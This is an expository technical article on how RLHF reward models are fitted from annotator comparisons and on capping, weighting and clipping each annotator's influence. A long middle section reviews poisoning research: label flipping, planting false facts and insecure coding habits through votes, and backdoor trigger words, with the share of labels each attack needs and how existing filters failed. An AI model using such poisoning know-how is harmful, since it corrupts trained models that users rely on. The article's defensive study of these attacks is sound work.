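# Limiting any single annotator's influence on a learned reward model

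## How annotators' comparisons become a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the response's score. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The people who make the choices are called annotators; papers also call them labelers, raters, users or voters. Their choices therefore affect how the trained language model behaves. Limiting one annotator's influence means capping how far that person's combined choices can move the scores, whatever those choices are.

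Research on limiting a single annotator's influence comes from computer security, voting theory and privacy. These fields use different terms for roughly the same quantity, and their work on the problem starts from the same training procedure.

### From two responses to a trained model

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

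Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the language model produces two responses. One praises the plan warmly, and the other points out that the revenue figures do not add up. An annotator picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, both responses and a single bit marking the annotator's choice. In some interfaces, annotators also rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to one bit before training. As Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so it may not be good.

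*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors and a reward model trained on 33,000 prompts to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons. During reinforcement learning, a penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and companies mix human labels with labels from AI models in proportions they do not publish.

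### The Bradley-Terry loss

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rate players from the results of their matches. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

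If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scored response is 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances.

Most reward models are language models with a small linear layer at the end. The network turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), and a vector of weights w turns the features into a score:

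r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

In practice developers usually train the whole network. Theorists often hold the features fixed and learn only w, as Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, do, because that case is simple enough for proofs. Write d for the features of the chosen response minus the features of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss for a single comparison is then

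loss(w; d) = −log σ(w · d) = log(1 + e^(−w · d))

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response outscores the other by a wide margin, and it grows roughly linearly with the margin when the other response scores higher. During training, each comparison pulls the weights in the direction d with strength σ(−w · d). This strength never exceeds 1, and it is near 0 for a label that agrees with the current model and near 1 for a label that strongly contradicts it. An annotator who disagrees with everybody else therefore pulls harder per label than one who agrees with the majority.

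A typical response appears in only one comparison, so there is too little data to score each response separately. The reward model has to generalise from features that responses share, such as flattery. When an annotator chooses between a more and a less flattering response about a business plan, the choice shifts the model's weight on flattery. This changes the score of every flattering response, including responses to prompts the annotator never saw.

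The model also assumes, as Sun and colleagues spell out, that each response has one fixed underlying value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that these biases vary independently from comparison to comparison. It therefore treats disagreement between people as noise around a common score. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly read the standard set-up as treating each label as a random draw from the whole population, and add that no true label exists because annotators may legitimately want different things. The independence assumption is hard to believe when one person labels dozens of pairs, since the same bias recurs each time, yet the loss gives sixty choices by one person the same weight as sixty choices by sixty people.

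### Influence follows volume

Let annotator i supply m_i comparisons, and let M be the total over all annotators. Standard training pools everything and minimises the average loss, which one can regroup by annotator:

F(w) = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_j loss(w; d_ij) = Σ_i (m_i/M) · F_i(w)

Here d_ij is the feature difference in annotator i's j-th comparison, and F_i is the average loss on annotator i's own comparisons. The fitted weights are a compromise between the annotators, and each one's say in the compromise is m_i/M, a share of the data. Nobody has to decide on these shares. They follow from who worked the longest. (InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs in each ranking, so there a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, and m_i is best read as a number of rankings.)

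Each annotator's share of the comparisons varies widely between datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers assessed them, or about 4% each on average. The researchers gave every comparison equal weight. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The median annotator made 67 comparisons, or 0.03% of the total. The busiest completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. If those 249 conversations were of typical length, that annotator made about 640 comparisons, or about 0.3% of the total.

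Limiting an annotator to a small share of the comparisons gives some protection, but less than it seems to. The share limits the annotator's effect on the training gradient, but how far the weights move depends on whether other comparisons oppose that effect. Suppose only one annotator ever compared responses that differ in some feature, and always chose the response with more of it. With no opposing comparisons, the pooled loss keeps falling as the weight on that feature grows without limit, even if the annotator supplied only a thousandth of the data. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in online voting, where a single malicious voter can set the score of any item that no honest voter has rated.

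### Labels, annotators and accounts

A limit can apply to one label, one annotator or one account, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the others.

A label-level limit bounds the effect of a single comparison. If one label can move the weights by at most c, an annotator with 67 labels may still move them by as much as 67c. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) make this objection to most earlier privacy work on RLHF in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, and define their guarantee over everything one person contributes. Label-level protection is the special case in which each person gives one label.

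At best, a dataset records which account made each comparison, not which person. One person may run several accounts to get around a per-account limit (security researchers call these Sybil accounts), and several people may share one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, so a customer with three IDs could have contributed 600. That cap applied to prompts, not labels, but a per-account cap on labels would have the same weakness. Companies have some control over the annotators they hire, whom they can monitor and check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers the other common source, ordinary users who pick between two responses while using a product, some attentively and some almost at random. A per-account limit on these users limits each person's influence only to the extent that sign-up checks stop people from opening several accounts.

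Many datasets don't even record which account submitted each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a well-known public dataset from Nvidia, is released with averaged scores and no annotator identities, and that few datasets have several people judge the same items and keep each person's labels. Without identities, no one can compute m_i or limit it.

### The definition of an influence limit

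Let D be a dataset made up of the annotators' contributions D_1, …, D_n, and let w(D) be the weights that a given training procedure produces from it. Let D′ be any dataset that agrees with D except in the contribution of one annotator, which may be missing or replaced by something else. The procedure has influence limit Δ if

‖w(D) − w(D′)‖ ≤ Δ

for every D, every choice of annotator and every permitted replacement. The limit is a worst case. It covers data that nobody has yet submitted, which is what separates it from a measurement of how much some existing annotator did in fact matter.

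One can instead state the limit for scores, as a bound on |r(x, y) − r′(x, y)| for every prompt and response, where r and r′ are the reward models trained on D and D′. In the linear case the first form implies this one: if no feature vector is longer than R, no score moves by more than RΔ. Allouah and colleagues use a score bound called L-Lipschitz resilience, under which discarding one voter changes each output score by at most L. Replacing a voter amounts to discarding one and adding another, so it changes a score by at most 2L. These bounds add, so F malicious voters can shift a score by at most F · L, and the guarantee weakens as F grows.

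A penalty on large weights gives pooled training a limit of this kind. If we add (λ/2)‖w‖² to F(w), and no feature difference d is longer than B, then replacing all m_i of annotator i's comparisons with m_i different ones changes the slope of the loss at the old solution by at most 2B · m_i/M. The penalty makes the slope rise by at least λ per unit of distance, so the new solution lies within 2B · m_i/(λM) of the old one. With B = 1 and λ = 0.01 as illustrative values, an annotator with a 0.03% share of the comparisons can move the weights by at most 0.06, and one with a 4% share by at most 8. If annotators may submit as many comparisons as they like, one person's share can approach 1, and the bound then approaches 2B/λ, here 200, which is too loose to be of much use. The argument also doesn't apply to a fully trained neural network, because its loss surface lacks the simple bowl shape that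 the last step relies on.

Limiting how much any one annotator can change the reward model serves three aims. The first is defence against poisoning, in which an annotator submits labels chosen to change what the model learns. Screening helps mainly against carelessness. Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks, but someone who reads every response attentively and always prefers the flattering one could well pass an attention test. Disagreement with other annotators is also poor evidence of bad faith, since InstructGPT's trained labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The second aim is fair aggregation, which needs a limit even if everyone is honest. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes training one reward model on pooled feedback as an implicit way of combining people's preferences. Under the shares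 above, this gives the person with 640 comparisons almost ten times the influence of the person with 67. The third aim is privacy. Zhang, Lei and colleagues give the example of investment advisers whose labels on financial recommendations could expose their strategies and risk tolerance. If no annotator can change the model by much, the model cannot reveal much about any of them. Differential privacy makes this a guarantee by adding random noise in proportion to the limit.

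### Eleven annotators and one trait

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose each annotator has a personal weight on a single trait, flattery, which is positive if they like flattering responses and negative if they dislike them. Ten honest annotators have the weights −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an eleventh reports a weight of 10.

Flattery is a realistic choice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one likely contributor. That effect came from a great many users together rather than from one. Current research also uses personal weights. Freedman represents each annotator by a short vector of weights on shared reward features, fitted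 to that person's comparisons, and allows negative weights so that one annotator can penalise what another rewards. The method this builds on requires non-negative weights that sum to one, so nobody could report a weight of 10.

The honest weights sum to zero, so their plain mean is 0. Adding the eleventh annotator raises the mean to 10/11, or 0.91, more than twice the weight of the honest annotator who likes flattery most. Suppose two responses differ only by one unit of flattery. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the honest annotators would choose the more flattering one between 40% and 60% of the time, while a reward model with a weight of 0.91 predicts 71%. A report of 100 would raise the mean to 9.09. The plain mean doesn't limit the eleventh annotator's influence, because they can move it to any value by reporting a large enough number.

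Pooled comparisons behave differently because each label carries only one bit, so an annotator can't enter a weight of 10. Suppose every comparison is of the kind just described, and the eleventh annotator picks the flattering response practically every time, as a weight of 10 implies. If all eleven supply equally many comparisons, the flattering response wins 6 out of every 11, and the fitted weight is log(6/5), or 0.18. If the eleventh supplies k times as many as each of the others, the fitted weight is log(1 + k/5). The eleventh annotator would have to label about 7.4 times as many comparisons as each of the others to raise the weight to 0.91. Without a cap on k, the weight is limited only by how many comparisons that annotator is willing to label.

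## How far one annotator can move an unprotected reward model

In the example with eleven annotators, everyone compared the same kind of response, so ten honest people could counteract the eleventh. Most topics in a real dataset don't have that many annotators. If only one person compares responses about one company's shares or one line of code, a handful of labels may decide what the model learns about it. Since 2023 several research groups have measured how few labels that takes by changing part of a training set, training a model on it, and looking at how the model's behaviour shifted. None of them studied a real case of an annotator misbehaving.

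### One user's votes

The weakest attacker in this research is an ordinary chatbot user, who can write prompts and vote responses up or down but cannot write the responses or edit the training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated such a user in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised for ICLR 2026). They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 pieces of feedback. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for other users' votes.

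One of the attacker's aims was to make the model assert that an invented animal, the wag, exists. The model picked the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". By comparison, an attacker who could write directly into the training data reached 97%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

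Two other targets were closer to what a real attacker might want. For false financial news, such as an invented fall in the S&P 500, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. For a coding habit that switches off a security check on web connections, the rate reached 53% in multiple-choice questions and 60% when the model wrote code freely.

The attack worked less well outside code. When asked open-ended questions, such as what a wag is or how the stock market was doing, the model still gave its original answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. It gave the false answer only after training on 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, and then in 16% of cases. A conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11% for invented animals and 8% for news, again with large amounts of data. Votes were thus effective at reinforcing a bad habit the model already had,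 but much less so at adding a new fact that it would state in answer to an open-ended question.

These experiments also used no separate reward model. The main ones used KTO, which trains the language model directly on single up or down votes. The researchers repeated the test for invented animals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preferences between pairs of responses. Both methods treat log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the response's score, where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO effects comparable to the KTO ones, but their results don't support this. With DPO, the false answer appeared about 11% of the time in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones. The vulnerability may well exist under both methods, but its size in this experiment depended heavily on the method.

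For anyone designing an influence limit, the most important result is that adding ordinary feedback did little to dilute the poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned news examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1%, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that these examples all push the weights in the same direction, while feedback on unrelated subjects pushes them in other directions and cancels very little of the change. This is close to the case of a feature that only one annotator ever compares.

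If they are right, a percentage cap gets weaker as datasets grow. A cap of 0.3% on a dataset of a million comparisons would let one person contribute 3,000, thirty times the 100 poisoned examples in this experiment. One person could also easily label 100 comparisons.

### The fewest labels that will do

A paid annotator usually has less freedom than a chatbot user in one respect, because the company supplies the prompt and both responses and the annotator only chooses between them. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker with only this power who wanted the model to write longer answers and so cost more to run. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, then trained a reward model and a language model, both starting from LLaMA-7B.

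The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The altered model wrote the longer answer on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the researchers flipped the same number of labels at random among the suitable candidates. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have had little reason to worry.

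Five per cent of that dataset is roughly 16,500 labels, far more than one person is likely to supply. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a much smaller share can be enough when the attacker's aim is narrower. The attacker, who could also only flip labels, tried to promote or demote chosen responses. On a LLaMA-7B reward model for safety, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded almost every time. In the other areas tested, which included simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, success often took between 1% and 10%. Removing a few votes can also change which model comes first in language model rankings fitted with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

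An attack that works with 5% of the labels doesn't prove that 5% is necessary. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked for the minimum. Take a reward model with fixed features, and let θ_i be the chance that an annotator prefers the first response in comparison i. Let d_i now be the first response's features minus the second's. At the best-fitting weights the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is zero, which means that

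Σ_i θ_i d_i = Σ_i σ(w · d_i) d_i

The labels appear only in the sum on the left. A dataset with N comparisons and n features has N labels, but the sum is a list of only n numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same sum give the same reward model. When N is much larger than n, many sets of labels lead to the attacker's target, and some change far fewer of the honest labels than others.

Write δ for the list of changes that some existing attack makes to the θ_i, and P for the projection that keeps only the part of δ that affects the fitted weights. If we measure cost as the total size of the changes, the cheapest attack with the same result costs at least

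‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖_∞

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest single entry. It costs at most ‖δ‖₁, the cost of the original attack, since the attacker can always keep that one. The upper bound drops to ‖Pδ‖₁ if that is smaller and the labels shifted by Pδ are still valid probabilities. If some of them would fall below 0 or rise above 1, a weighted mixture of δ and Pδ replaces Pδ in the bound. On synthetic data the cheapest attack always lay between the lower bound and the smaller of ‖δ‖₁ and ‖Pδ‖₁, and the lower bound was about three to four times smaller than ‖Pδ‖₁.

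With a single feature such as flattery, the lower bound simplifies to |Σ_i d_i δ_i| / max|d_i|, which is the total shift the attacker needs divided by the largest feature difference in any comparison. Suppose an attack flips 100 labels on pairs that differ by one unit of flattery, and the dataset also has pairs that differ by four units. The same shift then takes at least 25 flips, and 25 are enough if the attacker can find that many suitable pairs. Some labels are therefore more valuable to an attacker than others, and a cap on the number of labels each person may submit doesn't account for this.

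The lower bound also says something about a single untrusted annotator. If that person supplies k labels, every outcome they can bring about lies in the set of θ for which

‖P(θ − θ_O)‖₂² / ‖P(θ − θ_O)‖_∞ ≤ k

where θ_O stands for the honest labels. This resembles an influence limit with k in place of m_i, but it holds for one particular dataset rather than for every dataset the company might collect. It is also generous to the attacker, since it lets the k labels fall on whichever comparisons suit them best.

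Kusaka and colleagues then applied the method to real data, starting from the longer-answers attack, which flips 5% of the labels. They trained three language models with DPO. They needed 8–13% fewer flips on a safety dataset of 73,907 comparisons and 20–30% fewer on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, the method did not reduce the number of flips. Setting aside a fifth of that dataset for testing had left fewer training comparisons than the models have features.

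Those savings are modest, and some of them weakened the attack. For the smallest model on Anthropic's data, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. Even the smallest attack flipped about 5,600 labels. The mathematics also relies on idealised assumptions, such as an attacker who knows the features exactly and can set preference probabilities directly. For networks whose features change during training, the worst-case bound leaves the attacker with one equation to satisfy instead of n, which Kusaka and colleagues consider too pessimistic to describe practice. Theorists have also proved that one strategic annotator can ruin a policy in the worst case, but the measured attacks all needed a lot of data.

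### Annotators who write the prompts

An annotator who also writes prompts can do more with fewer labels. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, based their attack on how Anthropic's early dataset was collected, with the same crowdworker writing the prompt and judging the two responses. Their simulated attacker added a secret trigger word to some prompts and marked the more harmful response as the better one. The aim was to create a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until somebody types the trigger word.

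When 0.5% of the dataset's 42,537 comparisons (about 212) were poisoned, a reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B gave the safe response the higher score in 42.5% of test pairs containing the trigger, down from 73.3%. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 74.5%, about the same as before. A larger model with 13 billion parameters did no better.

An attacker needs few labels to plant a trigger word, for the same reason that few are needed for a rare topic. Honest annotators don't use the word, so none of their labels contradict the attacker's. But an attacker who wants harmful answers to ordinary prompts has to outweigh all the honest labels on similar prompts.

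The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the backdoor appeared only when they poisoned at least 5% of the data. With 3%, it appeared if they trained for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. They suspected that methods built to cope with disagreement among annotators also tolerate some sabotage. More recently, *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that with 1% of the data poisoned, a trigger worked about 62% of the time after PPO on models with two to three billion parameters.

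Rando and Tramèr concluded from the two-pass experiment that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. This appears to contradict what Hillel and colleagues found, but the training methods differ. In PPO, the language model is trained on the same prompts that annotators wrote, so the attacker's share also determines how often the trigger appears during this training. KTO has no such stage, so I don't expect one rule to cover both methods.

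In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who chooses the right examples can plant a backdoor with fewer poisoned examples. They used DPO to train three models, each with about seven billion parameters, on the same 42,537 comparisons. The attacker had inside access to a copy of the model trained on clean data and used it to rank examples by a rough measure of their effect on training. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

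On Llama 2 7B, after five passes through the data, well-chosen examples making up 0.5% of the data produced an average rating of 3.42. Random examples produced 2.26 at the same share and 3.43 at 4%. The advantage was small after two passes, when the chosen examples scored 2.09 and the random ones 1.99. At 0.1% of the data, about 43 examples, choosing them made no difference even after five passes.

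Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their 0.5% with the 3–4% they attribute to Rando and Tramèr (4–5% elsewhere in the paper). But Rando and Tramèr's own threshold of 5% was for a language model trained with PPO, and their reward models had already failed at 0.5%, with randomly chosen examples. When they poisoned the most harmful conversations instead, the attack on the reward model worked about as well as it had with random examples. Choosing examples carefully clearly helps an attacker against DPO, but the evidence that it helps against a separate reward model is weak.

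This method also has two limits for a single annotator. The most effective examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so an outsider who doesn't know which model a company trains would often pick the wrong ones. Without a trigger, even well-chosen examples had to make up about 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical.

### From shares of data to people

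Whether 0.5% or 5% of the labels is a lot for one person to supply depends on how many people did the labelling. InstructGPT's contractors would have supplied about 2.5% each if they had all done the same amount of work. Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers each supplied about 4%, and the median annotator in the five-country dataset of Zhang, Milli and colleagues supplied 0.03%. The table gives the smallest number of people who could have supplied each share of labels used in the experiments.

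| Share of labels | Effect reported at that share | Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers | InstructGPT contractors, assuming equal work | Median annotators in the five-country dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | A reward model favours the attacker's target (Wu and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5% | A trigger reverses a reward model's judgement (Rando and Tramèr) | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1% | A language model picks a false headline 73% of the time (Hillel and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 35 |
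| 5% | A trigger survives into the language model (Rando and Tramèr) | 2 | 2 | 175 |
| 25% | Harmful answers without a trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 7 | 10 | 871 |

In the two older datasets, one busy annotator had enough labels for every attack in the table up to 1%, and two had enough for a full backdoor. Spreading the work over thousands of people makes a large difference if they really are different people, but eighteen accounts is not many for a determined attacker to open. Wu and colleagues mention fake accounts, malware on annotators' devices and payments to hired annotators as ways to collect more labels than one person could supply.

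The conversion best fits Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, which poisoned examples at random. Attacks that pick the best labels from the whole dataset are harder for one annotator to carry out, because a company usually decides who sees which comparison. Suppose the 0.3% of labels that Wu and colleagues' attacker needs are scattered at random among the annotators. Someone who labels 4% of the dataset would see only about 4% of those comparisons, or 0.012% of all the data, and would have to do the rest of the damage with less useful labels. Random assignment therefore offers real protection, except when annotators or users write their own prompts and can create the comparisons they need.

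Asking several people to judge the same comparison also reduces each annotator's influence. If five people label it, one of them can move θ_i by at most 0.2, so an attacker has to falsify five times as many labels to shift the sum by the same amount. Few public datasets include these extra labels, which add to the cost of collection.

When a company has one AI model label most of its comparisons, a single annotator supplies most of the data. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so the crowd of ordinary users in Hillel and colleagues' experiment was in effect one labeller with 90% of the votes. Even if nobody has tampered with such a labeller, any tendency to favour long or flattering responses will appear in nearly all the labels, and other annotators will have supplied too few to offset it. A cap low enough to restrain one person would also discard most of an AI labeller's work, so the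 cap's designers would presumably be tempted to exempt it.

### What production systems may do differently

No one has published a test of these attacks on a commercial training process. The experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues say that companies may have safeguards they could not examine. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks for hostile labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's early work did. A company that checks labels or uses different prompts would face a different attack. Companies also combine human votes with other signals before training, and after several such steps a vote may count for much less than it did in these experiments. OpenAI did, however, train its withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on users' votes.

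Companies filter their data, but the published filters have done poorly against deliberate poisoning. Wu and colleagues tried several existing defences, but none worked consistently, and in the safety test their attack still succeeded almost every time. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of examples that the model fitted worst, expecting false labels to be among them, but missed most of the poison. Removing the examples it fitted best caught about 60% of the carefully chosen poison but missed the randomly chosen poison.

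None of the filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested uses information about who supplied an example. Two hundred votes about the same non-existent animal might each pass as an odd but honest opinion, but anyone who sorted the votes by account would probably notice them at once. A company that records which account cast each vote can sort them this way, and can also limit how much each account contributes before training begins.

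## Capping and clipping each annotator's contribution

A developer who knows which account made each comparison can limit every account's influence with a fixed rule, without judging who is honest. The mildest rule caps the number of comparisons an account may contribute. A stricter one gives every annotator the same weight, and the strictest also clips each annotator's contribution to a training step, which limits how much it can change the model. On their own, these rules add no random noise to training, whereas differential privacy combines clipping with noise.

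### A cap on the number of comparisons

Under a cap of K, the developer keeps at most K comparisons from each annotator and drops the rest. The developer should choose which to keep at random, since annotators who made the choice would keep the labels that help them most. With pooled training and a penalty on large weights, one annotator can move the weights by at most 2B · m_i/(λM), and the cap limits m_i, the number of comparisons from that annotator, to K.

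How much data a cap discards depends on how unevenly the comparisons are spread across annotators. In the five-country dataset, half of the 3,603 annotators made at least 67 comparisons. A cap of 67 would therefore discard at most half of the dataset and leave nobody with more than about 0.06% of the rest. In Anthropic's early data, about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of the comparisons, so capping each annotator at 1% of the original total would discard at least 60% of the data. Because at most 40% would remain, an annotator at the cap would then hold at least 2.5% of it.

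A percentage cap allows each annotator more contributions as the dataset grows, so a fixed number is safer. A cap of 67 would keep one account below the 100 false news items that were enough in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown that 67 would be too few to have the same effect.

### Equal weight for every annotator

A developer can avoid throwing data away by averaging twice, first within each annotator and then across annotators. With n annotators, the loss becomes

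F(w) = (1/n) Σ_i F_i(w)

Each annotator's weight is now 1/n instead of m_i/M. In the example with one-bit labels, the fitted weight on flattery stays at 0.18 no matter how many more comparisons the eleventh annotator labels than the others. Zhang, Lei and colleagues use the same idea in their private training method, which updates a linear reward model with the average gradient of each user's comparisons.

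The second average has to be unweighted, because weighting annotators by their number of examples would bring back the shares m_i/M. Federated learning often uses this weighting when a server combines the updates that participants (clients) compute on their own data, as in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

Weighting annotators equally gives someone who makes one comparison as much influence as someone who makes 640, so the first person's label counts 640 times as much as each of the second person's. This adds noise and makes Sybil attacks easier, since an attacker needs only one label per fake account to get a full share of influence. A compromise is to weight each annotator in proportion to min(m_i, K), where m_i is the number of comparisons they made and K is a cap. An account with one label then gets 1/K of a full share, and the developer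 still uses all the data.

In a linear reward model, averaging the gradients from each annotator's comparisons already limits that annotator's influence. Each comparison contributes the gradient −σ(−w · d)d, whose length is at most B, the largest allowed length of the feature difference d, so the average also has length at most B. If the annotator flips the label, the gradient becomes σ(w · d)d. Since σ(w · d) + σ(−w · d) = 1, the flip shifts the gradient by exactly d, regardless of w. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves this identity for a simple form of DPO and a similar one for linear reward models. An annotator who controls only the labels can thus shift their mean gradient by at most B. An annotator who also writes the prompts, and so influences d, may be able to shift it by up to 2B.

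### Clipping the gradient

The gradient of a neural network's score has no such built-in maximum, and an unusual prompt could produce a very long one. Clipping imposes a maximum. The developer computes annotator i's mean gradient g_i and replaces it with

clip(g_i) = g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖)

This leaves the direction alone and shortens any vector longer than C to length C. A plain gradient step with step size η is then

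w_new = w − (η/n) Σ_i clip(g_i)

Replacing one annotator swaps one vector of length at most C for another, and two such vectors are at most 2C apart. The step therefore changes by at most 2ηC/n. With 100 annotators, C = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.0002.

The developer has to average each annotator's comparisons before clipping, because clipping each comparison separately limits only the influence of each label, and someone with many comparisons gets that many times the allowance. Standard training can accidentally undo the averaging because it shuffles all the comparisons and processes them in small batches. If a developer split the five-country dataset into batches of 64, the busiest annotator's roughly 640 comparisons would be spread across about 590 batches. Nearly every one would be that annotator's only comparison in its batch, so clipping per annotator would be almost the same as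 clipping per label. To keep the per-annotator limit, the developer can sample annotators instead of comparisons and process each person's comparisons together.

If we clip the eleven annotators' reported weights on flattery to the range from −1 to 1, the ten honest weights stay the same and the eleventh falls from 10 to 1. The mean drops from 0.91 to 0.09, and it would be the same if the eleventh annotator had reported 100, since that would also be clipped to 1. With a weight of 0.09, the reward model predicts that people choose the more flattering response 52% of the time, compared with 71% before clipping.

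Clipping gradients works the same way, but the threshold has to match the gradients' size. With one-bit labels on pairs that differ by one unit of flattery, no annotator's mean gradient can exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 has no effect. When the weight is zero, the eleventh annotator's mean gradient has magnitude 0.5, while the honest annotators' are at most 0.1. Setting the threshold C to 0.1 reduces the final weight from 0.18 to about 0.04. It also slightly reduces the influence of the honest annotator who most dislikes flattery, and this side effect matters more when there are few dissenters.

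### From one step to the finished model

Limiting an annotator's influence on each training step doesn't automatically limit their total influence over thousands of steps. If two training runs differ only in one annotator's data, their weights differ after the first step. The other annotators' gradients then differ too, even though their data are the same.

Let δ_t be the distance between the two runs' weights after t steps. Suppose that every annotator's loss already has gradients no longer than C, so that clipping never needs to act. Then

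δ_(t+1) ≤ ρ · δ_t + 2ηC/n

where ρ measures how much the shared part of the training stretches or shrinks an existing gap. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived a recursion of this kind for training on one example at a time. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, small enough steps never widen the gap, and ρ = 1. If a penalty also makes the loss λ-strongly convex, so that its slope rises by at least λ per unit of distance, each step shrinks the gap and ρ = 1 − ηλ. Adding up the contributions of all the steps then gives a limit on the final weights:

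‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2C/(λn)

This is the earlier bound for pooled training, with B replaced by C and m_i/M by 1/n. The same argument about slopes proves it directly. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) has the same bound for single records, with C = 1.

For n = 100, C = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2. If two responses' feature vectors are a distance of 1 apart, replacing one annotator can change the gap between their scores by at most 0.2. If the model scored the two responses equally before the replacement, it would afterward predict that people prefer either one at most 55% of the time.

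A stronger penalty reduces how far one annotator can move the weights, but it reduces everyone else's effect just as much. At the solution, the penalty's gradient balances the annotators' average gradient, so the length of the weight vector is at most C/λ, which is 10 here. One annotator can move the weights by up to 2/n of that maximum, or 2%, whatever λ is, so only adding annotators can reduce one person's relative influence.

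If clipping shortens some gradients during training, this proof no longer applies as it stands. The clipped steps may not follow the gradient of any loss function, so the developer can't assume they shrink the gap.

### Graded comparisons

Some interfaces ask how much better one response is, which gives an annotator more room to exaggerate than a single bit does. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, studied models that cover both kinds of answer. Each item a has its own score θ_a, and r_ab is the reported strength of the preference for a over b. The fitted scores minimise

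(1/2σ²) Σ_a θ_a² + Σ_(ab) [Φ(θ_a − θ_b) − r_ab(θ_a − θ_b)]

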